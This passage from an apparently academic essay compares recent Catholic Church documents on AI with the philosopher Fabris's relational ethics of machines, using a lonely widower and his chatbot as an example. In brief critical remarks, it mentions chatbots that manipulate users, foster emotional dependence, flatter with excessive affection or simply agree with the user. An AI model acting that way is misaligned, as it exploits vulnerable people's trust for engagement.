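The Academy replied in 2020 that the Call was a first step. Paglia later added that human rights allow people with different worldviews to agree because these rights do not go into detailed legal rules. This is a fair defence of a founding text, but it has weakened with time, since the Salesforce announcement five years later still relied on the same short list. Mioli mentions a more practical guide, a June 2023 handbook on how organisations can turn ethical principles into working procedures. A Californian ethics centre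 produced it with a centre of the Dicastery for Culture and Education, and like the Call, it is not binding.

Santoro (2025), in *Chiesa cattolica e intelligenza artificiale*, offers a bolder defence. Drawing on other scholars, he argues that companies' own rules can work better than legislation, and he compares the Call to a concordat, a treaty between the Holy See and a state. He has a point about speed, because companies change technology faster than parliaments change laws. The comparison with a concordat is weaker, since a treaty creates legal obligations and the Call does not. Supporters of the Call can also favour legislation, since the Call treats legal regulation as indispensable in some cases and Santoro considers it desirable.

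Another criticism is that of "ethics washing". The Next Web reported accusations that companies use vague promises to deflect criticism and ward off regulation. The Call openly offers its signatories visibility, and Salesforce's statement on joining mentioned one of its own products, Agentforce, as a "trusted" innovation. Paglia had anticipated the suspicion, saying that the Academy was not sponsoring anything or entering exclusive partnerships, and that it was sharing part of the journey "without naivety" with those who were serious. His reply addresses doubts about the Academy's motives better than doubts about the companies' motives. Public reports on which products a company changed after signing would be more convincing, and signatories have already agreed to report on what they do.

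Mioli, an advocate of the Roman Rota (a Church court), makes a different objection in the church-law journal *Stato, Chiese e pluralismo confessionale*. He accepts algorethics as a "guardrail" for the machine but considers it insufficient, because chatbots that seem human can make users emotionally dependent, manipulate them and wear down their empathy. He proposes a second guardrail for users, called "moral-algo", which combines ethical and pastoral guidance with experimental rules for removing human-sounding language from the chatbot's answers and the user's prompts. For example, a chatbot would not tell a widower that it had missed him, and he would not ask whether it had slept well.

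The Call's section on education, one of its three areas, is mainly about curricula, access and social inclusion. It contains little to help a lonely adult deal with a chatbot, though a defender could cite it as evidence that the Call does not rely on design alone. Paglia thinks educating users is necessary but not enough, and he wants intermediate bodies to represent their ethical concerns at every stage of a system's development. This would give the widower some influence over the design, which Mioli's guidance for users would not.

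Mioli's pairing resembles Fabris's 2026 talk, which also called for ethics in both machines and their users. Both men also object to language that makes machines sound human, though this worry is common enough that each could have reached it independently. Fabris's question about other relations would remain even if Mioli's rules worked perfectly. For example, a widower who knows exactly what his chatbot is, and never says "please" to it, may still prefer its company to his daughter's.

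## Church documents on AI from 2024 to 2026

The Rome Call is a text for outsiders to sign, and the Academy for Life never made it one of its official documents. Between January 2024 and May 2026, two popes and two dicasteries published Church texts that deal with AI: two messages for World Communications Day, a doctrinal note and an encyclical. Human relations are far more prominent in these texts than in the Call's six principles, which brings them closer to Fabris. They share many of his practical conclusions, but often use "relation" in a different sense, and so differ from him on whether a machine can take part in one.

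### The heart and the tool

Pope Francis (2024) wrote *Intelligenza artificiale e sapienza del cuore*, on AI and the "wisdom of the heart", for the 2024 World Communications Day, the Church's yearly day on the media. He uses "heart" in the biblical sense, as the seat of freedom and of life's most important decisions, and as the place where a person meets God. Its wisdom lets people connect decisions with their consequences and the "I" with the "we". Machines can store and correlate far more data than people can, but in his view only people can work out what the data mean.

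Francis sees information as inseparable from lived relationships, which involve the body, a face and compassion. His example is the reporters who are wounded or killed so that others can see a war. He puts much of the blame on people who think they are completely self-sufficient and forget their social ties. Fabris would agree, because when he reserves full autonomy for human beings, he means the ability to set one's own norms, not independence from other people.

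Francis and Fabris differ more over technology. Francis describes AI as the latest in a long line of human aids, after the first tools, which extended the arm, and the media, which extended speech. He says any of them can serve love or domination, depending on the user's heart. This is close to the view of devices as tools, which Fabris rejects. Yet Francis also writes that algorithms are not neutral, and he asks how to make the criteria behind search engines more transparent. These two ideas are hard to reconcile, because a user's good heart cannot correct a search ranking that someone else has skewed.

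Francis says that simulation, though useful in some fields, becomes "perverse" where it distorts people's relations with others and with reality. He had been the subject of a deepfake himself, a realistic but false image. He does not ask whether a machine can be a party to a relation.

Francis is more specific about responsibility than the Rome Call. He asks how to hold platform companies responsible, as publishers are, for the content they spread and profit from, and he repeats his appeal for a binding international treaty on AI. He adds that regulation is not enough, because people also need a motive beyond the fear of sanctions. Fabris agrees, but he looks for that motive in ethics, whereas Francis looks for it in a spiritual life.

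### Fabris among the commentators

Fabris's clearest documented link to a papal text on AI is his essay in a 2024 book of commentaries on this message. Vincenzo Corrado and Stefano Pasta edited the book, which came out of a nine-year collaboration between the communications office of the Italian Bishops' Conference and a media education centre at the Università Cattolica. A review on the Milan archdiocese's website, Chiesa di Milano (2025), lists eighteen contributors, including Paolo Benanti, Luciano Floridi and Andrea Ciucci, who coordinates the Academy for Life's secretariat. Fabris's link to the message came through Italy's bishops, not the Holy See, and the contributors wrote after Francis had published it.

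Neither the review nor the newspaper notice announcing the book describes the argument of Fabris's essay. According to Chiesa di Milano, several of the essays dispute the word "intelligence". Fabris disputes it elsewhere, but that doesn't prove he did so in this essay. His ethics can still be compared with the message using his other writings.

The newspaper did print part of Floridi's essay, *L'intelligenza artificiale è un'opportunità per la rinascita spirituale?*, in which he reads the pope's "heart" as the start of a journey towards other people rather than a private refuge. He compares hearts to nodes in a network and calls the language of the message "relational". He also warns against taking AI for a new "Other", a different and higher intelligence that will save or destroy humanity. He writes that AI can act and pursue ends although it is neither biological nor intelligent. Fabris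 likewise accepts that machines act but denies that this makes them like people. Floridi, an agnostic, accepts much of the message without its theology, but says he would speak of spirituality as Francis does if he were "more courageous and more religious".

### Communion and interaction

In January 2025 the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education published *Antiqua et nova*, a doctrinal note on artificial and human intelligence. They wrote it mainly for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, who have the task of passing on the faith, but also for a wider public.

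The dicasteries begin with the word "intelligence", which engineers use in a functional sense, for the ability to produce suitable answers, however a system arrives at them. The Turing test is also functional, because a machine passes if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human being's. For the dicasteries, human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body and the emotions. The note's examples include a craftsman who sees a form in raw material and a friend who finds the right thing to say. Fabris is also suspicious of the Turing test. In his 2026 slides he calls Turing's imitation game a conjuring trick and asks whether machines are imitating people or people are imitating machines.

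The two dicasteries conclude that AI can perform tasks but cannot think. They accept that it often equals or exceeds human speed and skill, so better performance would not refute their claim, which rests on their definition of thinking and not on anything a test could show. Fabris usually applies a narrower criterion, whether an agent sets its own norms. In *Per un’etica dell’intelligenza artificiale nei sistemi socio-tecnologici*, Ambriola and Fabris (2024) also discuss in what sense machines can have a "consciousness" and how AI affects human community.

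The dicasteries and Fabris disagree mainly about what a relation requires. The dicasteries hold that people are by nature made for communion with each other, able to know one another, give themselves in love and learn through other people. They ground this capacity ultimately in the Trinity, the three persons of the one Christian God, whose life is an eternal gift of self. A chatbot has no self to give, so it cannot have a relation in this full sense. Fabris defines relation more broadly, without requiring feelings on either side.

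Whether the lonely widower has a relation with his companion chatbot depends on the definition. On Fabris's account he does, and the question is whether it opens or blocks other relations. On the dicasteries' account, he has an interaction that resembles a relation, and the resemblance is itself a danger. Their vocabulary better protects him from believing that the chatbot cares about him. Fabris's vocabulary makes it easier to explain why the evening conversations matter morally even if he has no such illusion, since they still change how he lives with other people.

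Later in the note, the dicasteries reject any attempt to pass AI off as a person, and treat it as a grave wrong when the aim is fraud. They also hold that only human beings are truly moral agents, because only humans decide freely and accept the consequences. Fabris, however, is willing to call machines "Artificial Moral Agents". The disagreement is partly about wording, since the dicasteries acknowledge that AI can make some choices autonomously and find solutions its programmers did not foresee, and Fabris leaves full autonomy and responsibility with people. Still, his phrase carries a risk that theirs avoids, because a company could blame its "moral agent" when something goes wrong, although nothing in Fabris's own view would excuse the company.

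Fabris and the dicasteries both want a human being to answer for what AI does, and the dicasteries ask for accountability at each stage of a decision. Fabris's broader idea of responsibility also covers the widower's daughter, who has made no decision about the chatbot. The note covers her too, but on the basis of the command to love one's neighbour.

Fabris and the dicasteries also write about work in similar terms. Kim Daniels, in a dossier by the Italian Catholic site SettimanaNews, quotes the dicasteries' warning that AI may benefit a few and impoverish many if employers use it to replace human labour rather than complement it. Fabris framed his chapter on the age of AI, in Fabris and Perla, as a choice between machines that work beside people and machines that replace them. Many writers on automation draw the same contrast, so the similarity does not show that either text influenced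 the other.

### Real encounters and simulated ones

Leo XIV, who became pope in May 2025, chose safeguarding human voices and faces as the theme of his first World Communications Day message. In *LX Giornata Mondiale delle Comunicazioni Sociali 2026*, Leo XIV (2026) accepts that AI can help with communication, but warns that people who avoid the effort of thinking and settle for AI's statistical compilations may in time wear down their cognitive, emotional and communicative abilities. He also fears that much of the creative industry will disappear as AI takes over the production of texts, music and video.

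This worry is different from anthropomorphism, because a student who knows that a chatbot is a machine can still let it write every difficult letter for her and lose the ability to write one. Fabris's fear of "voluntary servitude" is similar, but he traces it to people who see themselves as defective machines. Leo's student may rely on the chatbot only because she is in a hurry, not because she thinks badly of herself.

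Leo's view of relations is closer to Fabris's than the dicasteries' view is. He objects that people who replace other people with AI systems surround themselves with mirrors and lose the chance to meet someone who is really different from them. Without that difference, he says, there is no relation or friendship. Fabris also considers difference essential to a relation, and De Angelis used the same image of a mirror in his response to Fabris. But Fabris thinks a machine is different enough from a person to be the other party in a relation, while Leo thinks a chatbot reflects too much of its users back to them. A chatbot trained to agree with the widower supports Leo's view. One that contradicted him about his quarrel with his son would be a harder case, because Leo would have to say that the widower still lacks another person, and not just disagreement.

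In his message, Leo says that platform companies, AI model developers, lawmakers and users share responsibility. He particularly warns that chatbots that are always available and excessively affectionate can shape people's emotions without their noticing. This warning applies to the widower's situation more directly than any of the Rome Call's principles do.

Drawing on the message, the bishop of Otranto, in southern Italy, wrote in his letter for the day that the real encounter comes first and that people should fit their many channels of communication into it (Diocesi di Otranto, 2026). Fabris asks how much room to give online life alongside offline life, but his rule does not put either first. An online friendship that leads to others would satisfy his rule, even if the friends never met.

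Fabris's essay on Francis's message is his only known comment on these four texts. In 2026, Corrado and Alessandra Carenzio edited a similar volume on Leo's message. Daniel Arasa, a consultor of the Dicastery for Communication, wrote a chapter for it, according to the Pontificia Università della Santa Croce's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026). It is unclear whether Fabris also contributed.

### From relations to power

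Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on workers and capital. The Holy See Press Office noted the anniversary when it published the text ten days later. At the presentation, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández (2026), in *Discorso di Sua Eminenza Card. Víctor Manuel Fernández*, pointed out that the subtitle refers to safeguarding the human person "in the time of" AI. The encyclical also deals with war and other subjects, and is not an encyclical "on" AI.

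The theologian Anna Rowlands, who spoke at the same event, described the encyclical as a warning against a culture of power that is reshaping work, the family, education and politics (Rowlands, 2026, *Discorso di Anna Rowlands*). In her account, Leo wants the dominant forms of power to give way to shared ones. Her focus on power adds to Fabris's account of relations. He has answered Flavia Monceri's claim that everything is power, but his rule about promoting relations gives no way to measure how unequal a relation is. For example, the widower has a relation with the company that runs his chatbot, but only the company can change the chatbot overnight.

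The encyclical's interpreters describe the nature of technology much as Fabris does. Rowlands said that current technologies do not embody neutral views of the world. The Jesuit writer Antonio Spadaro went further in *Dialogo a caldo sull’Enciclica "Magnifica Humanitas"*, saying that AI has become a mental, cultural and spiritual environment rather than just a set of tools. Fabris and Floridi had both described digital environments years earlier, so the idea was widely available by 2026.

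This emphasis on power also raises more questions about responsibility. If a few companies can reshape work and schooling, one has to ask who gave them so much influence and whether anyone can take it back, as well as which engineer made a given mistake. Fabris's idea that people are responsible for "the relational context itself" allows for these questions, but he has said more about the ethical training of machines and their users than about who should own or control the machines.

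The encyclical also came with a change in how the Holy See handles AI. On 12 May, Leo set up a commission on AI made up of several dicasteries, at first under the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development. Giovanni Tridente (2026), in *“Magnifica humanitas”: attendendo l’enciclica*, saw this as a move away from the years when the Academy for Life and its language of algorethics dominated. He thought algorethics had been useful as a first exploration but was no longer enough. He wrote this before the encyclical came out, so he was forecasting its approach.

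### Do Fabris's conclusions need a creator?

The Church texts base human dignity and human relations on creation by God. Fabris has written about Christian faith, but he argues for his ethics of machines as a philosopher, and an atheist can examine every step of the argument. He reasons from the structure of action and from what people choose to do with it.

Most of his conclusions about machines do not depend on God's existence. For example, a navigation app follows norms that others have set, and its makers must answer for those norms. Giannini (2026) supports this in *La macchina mutevole e l'uomo*, a philosophical essay on the encyclical. Giannini begins from a secular view in which human beings and their technologies evolve together, but still denies that AI is a neutral tool and calls for accountable institutions and better education about AI.

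The premise matters more for what people owe one another. Suppose the widower develops dementia and can no longer choose his own norms. If that ability is what separates people from machines, he seems to belong with the machines. Daniels explains that in Catholic teaching, every person has an intrinsic dignity as an image of God, regardless of age or productivity. On this view, the widower's dementia does not reduce his dignity.

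Fabris could reply that autonomy determines who is responsible, not who deserves care. Others are still responsible for how they treat a man with dementia, even though he is no longer responsible for everything he does. This is a good reply, but it needs a reason why the man deserves care. In his article on the AI Act, Fabris appeals to equal dignity, which does not follow from his theory of action. He could base it on the capacity to suffer, but this would extend it to animals and would not by itself make all people equal. He could also base it on the widower's place in other people's lives, but this would do least for someone who has nobody left.

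Creation gives a firmer answer to those who believe in it. It also gives them a duty that applies whether or not they accept it, whereas Fabris holds that facts about interconnection bind only people who choose to act on them. But Genesis won't persuade a swindler without faith any more than Fabris's physics will. The argument also needs more than creation, since Christians believe God created stones too. It depends on the image of God, which the dicasteries explain partly through human reason. They treat reason as part of human nature, which a person keeps even when illness prevents them from reasoning. A sceptic can ask why that nature should matter if the person can no longer reason.

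Fabris therefore needs some premise about the equal worth of people. Several could serve, including creation and the human rights on which the Rome Call relies. Some Catholics have the opposite concern, that the Church now speaks too much like secular humanists. Fontana (2026), in *Magnifica humanitas, mille letture e un problema di linguaggio*, records accusations that the encyclical is too humanistic, a very negative reading by Bishop Joseph Strickland, and warm praise from the theologian Leonardo Boff.

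### An AI company at the presentation

The sharpest dispute about the Church's approach concerned the choice of Christopher Olah as one of the speakers when Leo presented the encyclical on 25 May. Olah is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The next day, in *Il Papa e il miliardario ateo*, Zambrano (2026) asked where ethics ended and marketing began. He compared the event to Leo XIII launching *Rerum novarum* beside the arms maker Krupp. He would have accepted a company representative at a conference, but he thought that an invitation to the official presentation of an encyclical gave Anthropic an advantage over its competitors and might lead some bishops to think of Claude as more Catholic than other AIs.

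Zambrano also pointed to a conflict with the encyclical. Leo calls for disarming AI, but Anthropic launched models for classified government work in 2025 and announced an agreement worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense. Zambrano acknowledged that the company's co-founder Dario Amodei opposes using AI in autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance on American soil. The conflict remains because these limits still allow plenty of other military work.

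Before the event, Tridente had made the case for the invitation to Olah, who is known for research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Tridente thought Olah's presence would bring technical knowledge and industrial responsibility into contact with theology and social justice. He also believed some people in the industry had realised that safety engineering is not enough once AI systems touch on conscience, pain and trust. Olah's speech gave another reason for the invitation, since in the passages Zambrano quotes he conceded that the pressures on a company can conflict with doing the right thing, and he welcomed the encyclical as conscientious criticism.

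This admission is a better argument for outside criticism of AI companies than for giving one of them a place on the platform. The Church could have learned as much from Olah by questioning him at a separate meeting, with a competitor and a critic of the industry present. Zambrano's complaint that Olah is an atheist is weaker, since atheism does not make his account of a machine wrong.

Olah's remarks about AI bear on Fabris's concern with anthropomorphism. He compared building an AI to bringing a fictional character to life, and said that such characters now talk to people and have jobs. He also said that researchers had found evidence of introspection in AI models and that he did not know what it meant. The comparison could help the widower, who knows that a character in a novel will not come to his funeral. But a chatbot, unlike a character in a novel, can reply to him at any hour, and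 the company that runs it may earn more the longer he talks to it.
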